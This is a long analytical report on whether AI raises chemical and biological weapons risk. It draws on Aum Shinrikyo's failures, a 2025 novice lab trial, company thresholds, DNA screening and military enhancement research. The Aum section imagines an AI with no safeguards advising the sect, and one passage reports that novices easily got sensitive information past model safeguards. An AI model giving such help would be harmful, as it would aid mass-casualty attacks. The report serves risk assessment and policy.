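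Biologists also find it harder than chemists to learn from failure. A chemist can measure the strength of a product in about an hour, while a biologist may need long tests, often on animals. When the biological attacks failed, Endo blamed the sprayers and other members blamed the bacteria. Nakagawa's tests of the botulinum liquid on mice had left him unsure, because he found no sign of poisoning but some of the mice died anyway.

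Secrecy made all this worse. Aum could not advertise for a bacteriologist, as a government would. It had to choose from the believers it trusted, and it could not ask an outsider what had gone wrong. It also built equipment it could have bought, partly to avoid leaving a trail, and its homemade sprayers kept breaking down. Because the leaders did most of the secret work themselves, a legal dispute over land in 1990 held up the weapons programme.

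Rank often counted for more than skill. Endo owed his position largely to his religious standing and his success in fundraising, and his programme continued despite repeated failures. Tsuchiya was the most capable scientist but ranked low, and when he objected to a poor production method, Murai scolded him severely. In late 1993 a member warned Murai that his design for a truck to spread sarin would catch fire. Murai went ahead, and during the attack the truck caught fire and the sarin badly poisoned one of the attackers. CNAS adds that leaders often exaggerated their progress to please Asahara.

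Asahara also wanted results quickly, so the sect began mass-producing its biological agents before anyone had shown that they worked. Nakagawa thought the sarin factory failed because its managers simply enlarged a laboratory procedure and did not know how to run such a large project. Hurried construction led to leaks, and the factory shut down in December 1994.

### What an AI adviser could have changed

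If Aum had been able to consult an AI with expert knowledge of all these fields and no safeguards, the AI could have filled some of the gaps in Endo's training. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) mentions a hypothesis that Endo failed to appreciate the difference between the botulinum bacterium and its toxin, which a chatbot could have explained. This example is weakened by the fact that Danzig and colleagues do not include the confusion among their five possible causes of the botulinum failure, which range from the organism that Endo started with to the amount the sect released.

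A second opinion would probably have helped Aum more. Any expert it recruited might have gone to the police, so it had to give up expertise to stay secret. An AI could have given the inner circle some of the knowledge of a bacteriologist, an engineer and a project manager without adding anyone who might talk. It could have recommended testing a product before making tonnes of it and explained why a laboratory procedure often fails in a factory. If the sect had used a downloaded open-weight model, no company would have had a record of its questions.

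But the sect already had some good advice and ignored it. Murai dismissed a correct warning about the truck, and he might have dismissed the same warning from a machine. Nakagawa said that everything the sect did depended on Asahara's mood. An AI would also have had to rely on what members typed. If Endo described a failed attack and blamed the sprayers, and nobody had reliable measurements of the bacteria, even an excellent adviser could have done little more than list the possibilities. Advice alone also could not have given Endo hands-on experience, supplied a dangerous strain or stopped the neighbours from complaining about the smell.

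### Hard weapons or avoidable mistakes?

One reading of the case is that these weapons, especially biological ones, are very hard to make. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the CNAS research, calls the biological failure "over determined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. The sect probably never obtained a dangerous organism. Bleek thinks that if it had, it would have struggled to grow the organism, almost certainly exposed its own members, and sickened few other people with its crude methods. Asahara came to a similar view, deciding that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make terrorists waste their time.

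Later history gives this reading some support. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that after the Tokyo attack, prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. Terrorists did not do so, though perhaps because few groups tried. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) also finds that no early study comparing chatbots with the internet showed a statistically significant uplift. The larger of two such studies it lists had 100 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect, and it used GPT-4, which today's best models far surpass.

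The opposite reading is that Aum failed through errors an expert would have caught. Bleek himself writes that its struggles had as much to do with bungling as with the difficulty of the weapons. Danzig and colleagues stress that the sect persistently corrected itself, replacing bad equipment and switching from biological to chemical weapons when the biological ones failed. Nakagawa believed the sect would have mass-produced sarin within a few more years. An adviser might have shortened that time considerably.

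A failure with several causes, each enough to stop the attack, is reassuring only if AI would have fixed few of them. As a made-up example, suppose an attack requires five independent steps and the group has a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding at each. Its overall chance is then 1 in 100,000. If AI raises the chance at one step to 1 in 2, the overall chance rises only to 1 in 20,000. If it does so at three steps, the overall chance is 1 in 800, and at all five it is 1 in 32.

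For sarin, the evidence favours the second reading. Aum had made a working product, and it was held back mainly by poor planning, haste and hierarchy. For biological weapons, the first reading is more convincing, because several of the missing steps required laboratory practice or a dangerous organism, and an adviser can provide neither. That judgement rests on one unusual sect, and Endo never gave the researchers his account.

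Experiments could test whether better advice would have prevented Aum's mistakes. Researchers could give people with a background like Endo's a harmless organism and several months in a laboratory, some with AI and others with only the internet, and record where each person gets stuck. If both groups stall at the same steps, the task itself is the obstacle. If the people with AI get past those steps, Aum's mistakes were the kind that advice can prevent. The 2025 laboratory trial made a similar comparison with beginners. The history of state weapons programmes would help too, because if teams with the right training also needed years of failures, better advice would have saved Aum less time.

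Laboratory experiments can't show whether a frightened, hierarchical group would follow good advice. Court records and interviews from other failed plots are a better source, because they may show how often someone in the group knew the right answer and was overruled.

### The signs that police missed

Japanese police had reasons to investigate Aum more than five years before the Tokyo attack. After the Sakamoto family disappeared in 1989, relatives found one of the sect's badges in their home. Police visited the sect 16 days after the murders, but Asahara and several of the killers had already gone to Germany. In 1993, people living near an Aum building in Tokyo complained of a foul smell. According to Bleek, officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. That September, Australian customs officers found chemicals in the luggage of a group from the sect, including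 acid in bottles labelled as hand soap. Endo and Nakagawa each paid a fine of 2,400 Australian dollars.

After the Matsumoto attack, police focused on a neighbour who kept chemicals at home. They did so even though the gas had put his wife in a coma and the intended victims were judges in an Aum case. Residents near the sect's factory complained of fumes in July 1994. In November police found traces of sarin production in the soil outside, and newspapers reported this on 1 January 1995. Japan had no law against making poison gas, so police needed evidence of some other crime. They eventually used fingerprints to link a member to a kidnapping and planned a raid for 22 March. The sect learned of the plan and attacked the subway two days earlier.

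Danzig and colleagues blame a fragmented police system, wide freedom for religious groups and a general lack of concern about terrorism. The signs were also scattered across several Japanese police forces and another country. They suggest that someone who knew only about the plan to mine uranium in Australia would have thought the sect strange but basically harmless, while someone who saw only the chemical work would have thought it formidable.

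Even this lax policing set back the sect's weapons program. When police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the others assumed a raid was coming and dismantled their weapons facilities. Bleek concludes that police should respond firmly to a group's early, smaller crimes. Aum first hid an accidental death, then murdered a witness, a family, and later train passengers.

Several of the best clues came from the sect's mistakes, such as the smell in Tokyo and the leaks at the factory. An AI that helped Aum avoid those mistakes would also have removed some of the evidence, but it would not have hidden the murders, the land deals or the purchase of chemicals by the tonne.

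## Does AI help beginners in the laboratory? The 2025 biology trial

Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed partly because its leader had little practice with bacteria. In the summer of 2025, a team in Massachusetts ran a trial with 153 beginners to test whether AI makes up for a lack of practice.

Such help causes the most alarm in biology. Organisms reproduce, so a tiny sample can become a large quantity, and contagious organisms spread without further effort by the attacker. Most of the equipment and ingredients also have peaceful uses. Governments restrict dangerous strains, but no barrier in biology is as strong as the controls on uranium. More of the protection therefore comes from the skill the work requires, some of which AI might supply.

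### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They recruited people around Boston, four-fifths of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any frontier model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, in versions without the usual safety filters.

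The trial offered 39 four-hour sessions. Its five tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The researchers stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included useless ones, and try again when they failed, without asking another person for help. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, so they could not later switch to one that made the results look better.

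| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells to the required standard | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) |

AI made no detectable difference on the main measure. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, with the clearest gap in growing cells. If AI had no effect, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time, just above the 5% that researchers usually accept. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, that chance fell below 5%. But the trial compared several tasks and counted people in two ways, so one result below 5% could still be luck.

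The results were more consistent for the smaller steps. The researchers tracked 22, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group succeeded. That count overstates the evidence a little, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. AI users also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the organisation that ran the trial, describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

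### What the result rules out

Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. This analysis was *post hoc*, or not part of the original plan. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have cut success by about a quarter, raised it to 2.6 times the internet-only level, or had any effect in between. They estimated the probability that AI helped at about 86%.

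Although the interval is wide, the trial would almost certainly have detected an effect if the models of mid-2025 had made beginners five or ten times as likely to succeed. The models could still have doubled the chance of success, as the earlier worked example assumed for production.

The result on the main measure is just as uncertain. 5.2% of participants finished with AI and 6.6% without it, and the interval around the ratio of those rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the true rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. Both predictions were far too high, but their ratio, 2.25, is still inside the interval. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial this size would have failed to detect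 the effect nearly two times in three.

These success rates also don't apply directly to an attacker. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, some in simplified form. A real beginner would have to set up the laboratory, obtain the materials and join the steps together, so the chance of success would be lower. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and could study at home, which the trial forbade.

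The models are the most dated part of the trial. Participants mostly had systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived two weeks before the end. By late 2026 each company had released several stronger generations, so the interval may not apply to current models.

### Bad advice or missing skill?

The result surprised most of the specialists who had made forecasts, because the models had done well on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models and had a researcher on the trial, notes that o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The beginners mostly failed even though they had access to o3.

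Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and those who used AI most were no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn from a video than from text. Over the weeks, AI users lost some confidence in the models, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

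The models also gave bad advice. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks to see how much this mattered. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, focus on how participants chose the pieces and method for the DNA task, a step that required no manual skill. The notebooks show that only 29 people in the AI group used a combination that could have worked, although the original analysis had counted 56 as requesting the right materials. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56), and bench work may have been less of an obstacle than it first seemed.

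If a better model had given a workable answer to all 60 people who got as far as requesting materials, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. The 41% is a generous assumption, because the people who accepted bad advice may also have been less careful in the lab. Still, this one kind of error could have hidden a substantial effect. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. That is good evidence about the advice, but only another trial could show how many more beginners would finish the task with it.

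In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object to treating all practical skill as one obstacle. Basic techniques take days or weeks to learn, and 7,500 students, some still at school, compete each year to engineer biological systems. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes can take years. Jia and colleagues think the simplest routes to harm require only the basic skills.

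The trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners. But about 19 in 20 participants failed to complete the core sequence. Of the 29 AI users who chose workable DNA and a workable method, 17 still failed at that task. Eight weeks was long enough to learn some of the skills but too short for most people to combine them.

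### Plans on paper

Before this trial, most studies had tested only planning. In RAND's 2024 red-team study, teams acting as attackers planned a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reports 15 teams and no significant difference between the two groups. The p-value was 0.64, so chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the one RAND saw. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large benefit, and model refusals also interfered with the test.

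Later models helped people more on written tasks. The same comparison lists a 2024 trial in which Anthropic found no significant benefit for 30 experts using Claude 3. In a later controlled trial, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, and the ratio for the smaller Sonnet 4 was 1.70.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found a larger effect when beginners worked on biology problems using a computer. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so the beginners were not getting the full benefit of the models. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

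The lower end of that interval is just above the upper end of the laboratory trial's. The laboratory trial measured completed tasks rather than accuracy, so subtracting one result from the other would not be meaningful. But the contrast fits the view that AI helps beginners much more with analysis than with physical work.

Laboratory robots could narrow that gap. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models match or exceed experts at biology tasks that also require software skills. In one demonstration, an older OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions that a robot used to assemble DNA. This removes some of the manual work from a standard procedure, but someone still has to own the robot, supply it and notice when the result is wrong.

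A November 2026 trial by the AI company Reflection was again limited to planning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small comparison of the company's Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, in which beginners planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection wanted to know how much risk releasing Beam would add when Kimi K3 was already available, so the trial does not measure how much more Beam helps than a search engine. The company says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

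Experts may benefit more than beginners, because they can ask precise questions and reject bad answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training may gain more than complete novices, while specialists mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. In one of Anthropic's 2026 planning trials, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable. METR calls for pilot studies of expert teams but expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is hard to define when the task is to invent something new.

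### Where companies set their thresholds

METR counted four launches of new frontier models during the eight-week trial. A company typically has only days or a few weeks between the end of training and release. The trial took four people more than a year of work and cost $1.9 million. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

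In the meantime, companies judge each model against thresholds they set. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model reaches *CB-1* if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain known weapons and use them, with the potential for catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic technical background, so Hong's participants were close to the people this threshold describes. *CB-2* concerns novel weapons, which would require far more expertise.

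According to the notes, Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. In June 2026, Anthropic similarly treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It called the decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2, and gave Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5. It judged that the earlier Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability to make such weapons.

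The wording of CB-2 matters for Mythos 5. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks company policies, explains that the threshold used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. A model now meets it only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. This looks like a higher bar, although Anthropic calls it a clarification, because a model can greatly help an expert team without replacing its best member. Under the old wording, a model that significantly helps well-resourced actors might have been harder to place below the threshold.

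Outsiders have checked these judgements only in part. The summary of the Mythos 5 system card cites METR's testing for a separate conclusion, but names no outside tester for the conclusion on weapons. MCNAIR later reviewed Anthropic's decision that the next version, Mythos 5.1, was also below CB-2. The reviewers worked from public evidence, so they could assess the reasoning but not repeat the tests. They noted that the decision depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of expert labour. The newest automated CB-2 test they knew of dated from May.

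Hindustan Times reports that the UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. The money may pay for better tests, but the lab will partly depend on companies whose models it is likely to examine.

OpenAI's scale is similar. Under the framework it published in April 2025, a model counts as High if it could meaningfully help people with basic training to create known biological or chemical threats, which makes High roughly equivalent to CB-1. The next level, Critical, includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for biology. The company first gave a model this rating in July 2025, as a precaution, without firm evidence that the model could give a beginner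 such help.

These ratings are the companies' own judgements, and no trial like Hong's with the 2026 models appears to be public.

### Models that design new biology

Besides chatbots, biologists use AI models trained on DNA or protein data instead of ordinary text. These models can propose sequences that do not exist in nature. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two of them, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for *phages*, viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses that killed *E. coli*. Phages do not infect people, and doctors hope to use them against resistant infections.

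Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk "relatively limited", according to a Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis on enikos.gr. The analysis describes specialised models as the larger worry, because a future one might predict which changes would make a pathogen more contagious or more deadly. Some of these models are small, so a company or government that monitors only the largest general-purpose systems could miss one trained on the right biological data.

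Much more work is needed to turn a designed sequence into a weapon. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in the magazine's Japanese edition, describes how a drug-discovery AI working in reverse took six hours to generate designs for 40,000 molecules predicted to be toxic. The researchers did not make any of them. Someone would have to produce each design, test it and discard the failures, which takes the kind of laboratory that the beginners in Hong's trial were only starting to learn to use.

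### How researchers judge the danger

Some researchers expect the risk to rise sharply. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that develops virology tests for AI, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the next year could bring either a major AI-enabled disruption or "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident". There is some reason for worry, because models improve faster than researchers can run trials, and the bad advice that held back the 2025 beginners is the sort of fault newer models correct. Anthropic has also reported pathogen questions that seemed to come from state laboratories, which suggests that skilled people are interested.

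Others emphasise how much work remains after an AI gives advice. METR says the trial made current risk look lower than most experts had inferred from written tests, but warns that trials may underestimate what a practised user could achieve. MIT Technology Review reports that quite a few scientists consider existing precautions sufficient. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project or carried out unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous organism. That is reassuring, but AI agents capable of much laboratory planning are so new that this record covers only a short period.

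The evidence best supports a position between these two. AI now supplies much of the knowledge that beginners lack, but the best direct test found at most a modest benefit in hands-on laboratory work. Hausenloy's one-year forecast also depends on intent, materials and delivery, which no laboratory trial measures. There is more reason for caution about trained teams than about beginners, because trained teams are already past the stage where most of Hong's participants failed.

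A larger trial could change this assessment. METR gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result with clear consequences for policy. If about 7% of beginners finished without AI and 22% with it, AI would have more than tripled their success rate, which is above the upper end of the 2025 interval.

### Screening orders for DNA

Controlling materials would be useful whichever researchers are right about skill. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that build it to a written sequence, and others use benchtop machines that make it on site. A supplier that *screens* an order compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins and checks who the customer is. If the order looks suspicious, the supplier can refuse or report it. Screening works even when the customer got the sequence from an AI that no company controls.

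*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces nucleic acid screening to a scare in 2002, when scientists built poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Over the following years, private groups developed screening software for voluntary use. In April 2024 the White House made federal funding for life sciences research conditional on using suppliers that screen, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. But the framework relied largely on suppliers to vouch for their own screening.

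A stricter policy replaced it on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers will have to buy DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, will verify the screening software and test it with simulated attacks. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years, and the new machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

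Endy calls the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in the journal *Science*. But he doubts that the agency will get enough money to do the work in time. The policy binds only buyers with federal research funding, and biosecurity researchers have described other gaps. NTI wants Congress to combine two existing bills into a law that covers every supplier. Scientists, technologists and former White House officials made a similar demand in June in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

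*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules may also lead foreign companies to adopt screening, so that they keep access to American customers. It also examines parallel efforts in the UK, the European Union and New Zealand. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a target that more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines will screen both orders and customers by 2030. They write for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped pay for Hong's trial. They want legitimate orders to stay cheap and easy, and public rules to leave a would-be attacker unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

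Even very good screening would not stop every attempt, because some dangerous organisms don't come from DNA suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University calls screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also save lives in a natural epidemic.

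## Super-soldiers: military programmes to enhance people

Armies can also use biology to change their own soldiers, and they tried this long before AI. In the Second World War, German troops took methamphetamine, and British and American aircrews took Benzedrine, another amphetamine. Such drugs mainly keep a tired person close to normal performance. *Augmentation Nation* (Davis, Dajee and Bhayana, 2025), a policy paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, calls this *optimisation*, meaning improvement up to the limit of human biology, and reserves *enhancement* for going beyond it. Only enhancement would produce a super-soldier, and most of what armies use today is optimisation. *Tracing the Future Soldier's Tech Stack*, a September 2026 survey of American equipment and research projects in War on the Rocks, describes existing capabilities as "relatively modest".

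### From pills to genes

Stimulants are the oldest and best-tested method. In 2000, John Caldwell and colleagues at a US Army laboratory reported keeping six helicopter pilots awake for two 40-hour periods, once on the drug modafinil and once on a placebo. The pilots flew a simulator better on the drug, but some felt sick or dizzy. The US Air Force later approved modafinil for some aircrews. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, now wants finer control over when a drug acts. The Sociable's *DARPA 'Firefox' to advance brain-computer interface speed, scale & performance* (2026) describes a programme called AWARE, which would use near-infrared light to switch a drug on and off in the brain after a soldier has lost sleep.

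Exoskeletons are powered frames that support the wearer's limbs. In 2013 US Special Operations Command began work on TALOS, an armoured exoskeleton that the press nicknamed the Iron Man suit. By 2019 the command had concluded that the prototype was unsuitable for close combat and abandoned the complete suit, though it kept developing some of the parts.

Armed forces already use wearable monitors. The US Space Force tracks fitness with Garmin watches, and the Air Force is paying for a $1.2 million study of headsets that record brainwaves, according to Military Times' *AI-powered military neurotech* (2026). The start-up running the study, Neurable, already sells $500 headphones that suggest a "Brain Break" when the wearer's attention fades. Its researchers will compare participants' brainwaves with their performance on tasks such as memory tests, with and without enough sleep. In January, Neurable's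 co-founder expected to finish within two years, so there is no result yet. A successful headset would show soldiers when to rest but would not reduce the amount of rest they need.

No army is publicly known to have edited a soldier's genes. DARPA's D-PECHE project is at a much earlier stage. Its researchers will try to add and remove chemical marks on DNA, which can change how genes behave without altering the genetic sequence. The Sociable's *DARPA 'D-PECHE' Looks to Epigenetic Modification for Human Cognitive Enhancement* reports that DARPA lists better cognitive performance among the possible uses, but the planned work uses test tubes and cell lines.

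*Our military is playing God in a race against China* (2026), an opinion article in The Blaze, says the Pentagon is spending $11 million on redesigned red blood cells and describes hypothetical veterans whose blood stays altered for life. War on the Rocks describes a proposal for cells that would improve performance only temporarily. Red blood cells live for about four months, so the effect of a transfusion would fade. A permanent change would require editing the bone marrow that makes the cells.

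### A brain interface without surgery

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and converts it into commands for a machine. Some interfaces also stimulate the brain. The most precise ones use surgically implanted electrodes. A paralysed patient may accept the risk of surgery, but a healthy soldier has little reason to. In 2018 DARPA announced the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme, or N3, which aimed to develop devices that match implants without surgery. DARPA hoped soldiers would one day use them to control swarms of drones or defend computer networks.

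DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* describes the target as a portable device that could record from and stimulate 16 separate points within 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue in 50 milliseconds. That volume is a cube about 2.5 millimetres across, or roughly one part in 80,000 of a human brain, though a user could wear several devices. The main obstacle was that skin, skull and brain tissue scatter and weaken every kind of signal.

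DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) names the six teams and their methods.

| Team | Recording | Stimulation | Anything inside the body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battelle | Particles that turn neurons' electrical signals into magnetic ones | The same particles in reverse | Yes, particles |
| Carnegie Mellon | Light guided by ultrasound | Overlapping electric fields | No |
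| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) | Light that detects tiny changes in tissue | None listed | No |
| PARC | None listed | Ultrasound combined with magnetic fields | No |
| Rice | Scattered light | Magnetic fields acting on altered neurons | Yes, genetic changes |
| Teledyne | Sensors for the brain's magnetic fields | Focused ultrasound | No |

Codon's *DARPA Neurotechnology*, a history of the agency's brain research, puts the budget at at least $125 million, of which Carnegie Mellon University received $19.48 million. The plan allowed 12 months to test components, 18 to build complete systems and test them on animals, and 18 to improve them and run human trials. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program* quotes the leader of the PARC team calling this "an aggressive timeline".

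### What N3 produced

Battelle (2020) reported at the end of the first phase that its particles could read from and write to neurons precisely, though this was the company's own claim. The team planned to inject the particles into the bloodstream and guide them to the brain with a magnet. Battelle expected human tests only if it reached the third phase.

The Rice researchers published a clearer demonstration in *Wireless activation of targeted brain circuits in less than one second* (2022). They genetically altered fruit flies so that certain neurons would respond to heat, then injected iron nanoparticles. A magnetic field warmed the particles, and the flies spread their wings about half a second later. This was about 50 times faster than the best earlier method of its kind, but N3's target for a complete device was 50 milliseconds. The team's leader, Jacob Robinson, said that matching the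 brain's natural precision would probably require a response within a few hundredths of a second. DARPA called this approach "minutely invasive", which seems to understate how invasive it is, since it requires genetically altered neurons.

Johns Hopkins APL found a new signal by using laser light to measure how the tissue around neurons moves, by tens of nanometres, when they fire. The project's leader, David Blodgett, explained in APL's *A New Path to Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface* that a device needs both a usable signal and a way to record it through the scalp and skull. The 2024 result dealt with the signal. In 2019, APL had planned to progress from a prosthetic limb to a drone swarm and then to a real cyber-defence exercise.

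DARPA now lists N3 as complete but gives no final results. Geo News' *Pentagon's 'mind control' program EXPOSED* quotes a 2023 update saying that one team had begun testing on people, and treats the lack of updates since then as suspicious. It also calls N3 a secret project, but DARPA had announced it publicly and named every team.

A successor programme, Firefox, gives a better idea of what N3 achieved. DARPA's *Proposer Day*, a notice for a September 2026 meeting, says the agency has an optical system that can record neural signals in humans without surgery. That sounds like APL's method, though the notice does not name APL. DARPA now wants researchers to find ways to steer the light across more of the brain and process the resulting data. Its August announcement set a goal of 100 channels, but DARPA later changed the wording to "high-channel". N3 therefore seems to have produced a promising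 way of recording the brain, but there is no public evidence that it produced a headset a soldier could use to fly an aircraft.

Earlier programmes had a similar record. Codon counts at least 40 DARPA neurotechnology programmes over 24 years, costing more than a billion dollars, and finds that almost none led to technology that troops or veterans widely use. One of the most successful produced a memory implant, which researchers tested in more than 40 people with epilepsy. With stimulation, patients did 37% better on one task, picking out a picture they had just seen. But the electrodes were temporary, and nobody turned the device into a product.

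### What is known about China

The best-known claim about Chinese super-soldiers comes from a December 2020 *Wall Street Journal* article by John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence. He wrote that China had tested people in its armed forces in the hope of creating biologically enhanced soldiers. He published no evidence, and China's foreign ministry rejected the article as lies. A year later, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes, citing military biotechnology that included "purported brain-control weaponry".

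Official Chinese documents show interest in the subject. The 2017 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Chinese military's National Defence University, treats biology as a new area of military competition. The science ministry's 2024 ethics guidelines permit some strictly supervised research on brain interfaces that enhance healthy people. Neither document shows that enhanced troops exist.

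The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2023 that a team at the academy had added a gene from the tardigrade, a tiny, very hardy animal, to human embryonic stem cells. Most of the altered cells survived radiation that would normally have killed them. The team suggested that the work might lead to soldiers who could survive nuclear fallout, but it had tested only cells in a dish.

Davis and colleagues go further, warning that China could lead the world in biological enhancement by 2030. But they attach "reportedly" or "reports indicate" to several of their main claims. They also treat the Chinese scientist He Jiankui's gene-edited babies of 2018 as a sign of official permissiveness. He was trying to make the children resistant to HIV. A Chinese court imprisoned him for three years, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. His case is good evidence that oversight was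 weak in 2018, but it only weakly supports the claim that China has a military programme. The Blaze claims that the academy has "openly experimented" with gene editing to improve endurance in Himalayan troops, but cites no source.

The Chinese military's interest in human enhancement and China's laboratory research on it are well documented, but the existence of enhanced Chinese soldiers is not. A Chinese analyst could make much the same case against the United States using DARPA's public notices.

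### What AI adds

AI has already improved the decoding of brain signals. Researchers record a person's brain activity during a known action, such as pressing a key, and train a model to recognise the matching pattern. A second model, trained on language, can then correct unlikely letters, as a phone's autocorrect does. Dolan, in *Scientists decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgery*, describes how Meta's Brain2Qwerty system did this for 35 volunteers, using scalp sensors or a magnetic scanner. With the magnetic recordings, it got 29% of characters wrong on average, and 18% for the best participant. If the errors were independent, a five-letter word would come out right only about 18% of the time (0.71⁵). The volunteers were typing on a real keyboard, so they didn't need the system.

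Implants work much better. *Brain implant lets paralyzed patients type with their thoughts at near-able-bodied speeds* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a trial in which one of two paralysed patients typed 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. Better models will probably narrow the gap, but they cannot recover information that never reaches the sensor, which is why APL spent years looking for a new signal.

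Language models can also make weak brain signals more useful. Shore News Network's *Rutgers Engineers Build AI System That Turns Brain Signals Into Words* reports that people wearing a cap of scalp sensors communicated two to three times as fast when a language model suggested phrases. The cap detects which item on a screen the user is concentrating on and cannot read private thoughts. Such suggestions could be dangerous in combat, because a model that fills gaps with the most likely words will do worst when a soldier has to send an unusual order.

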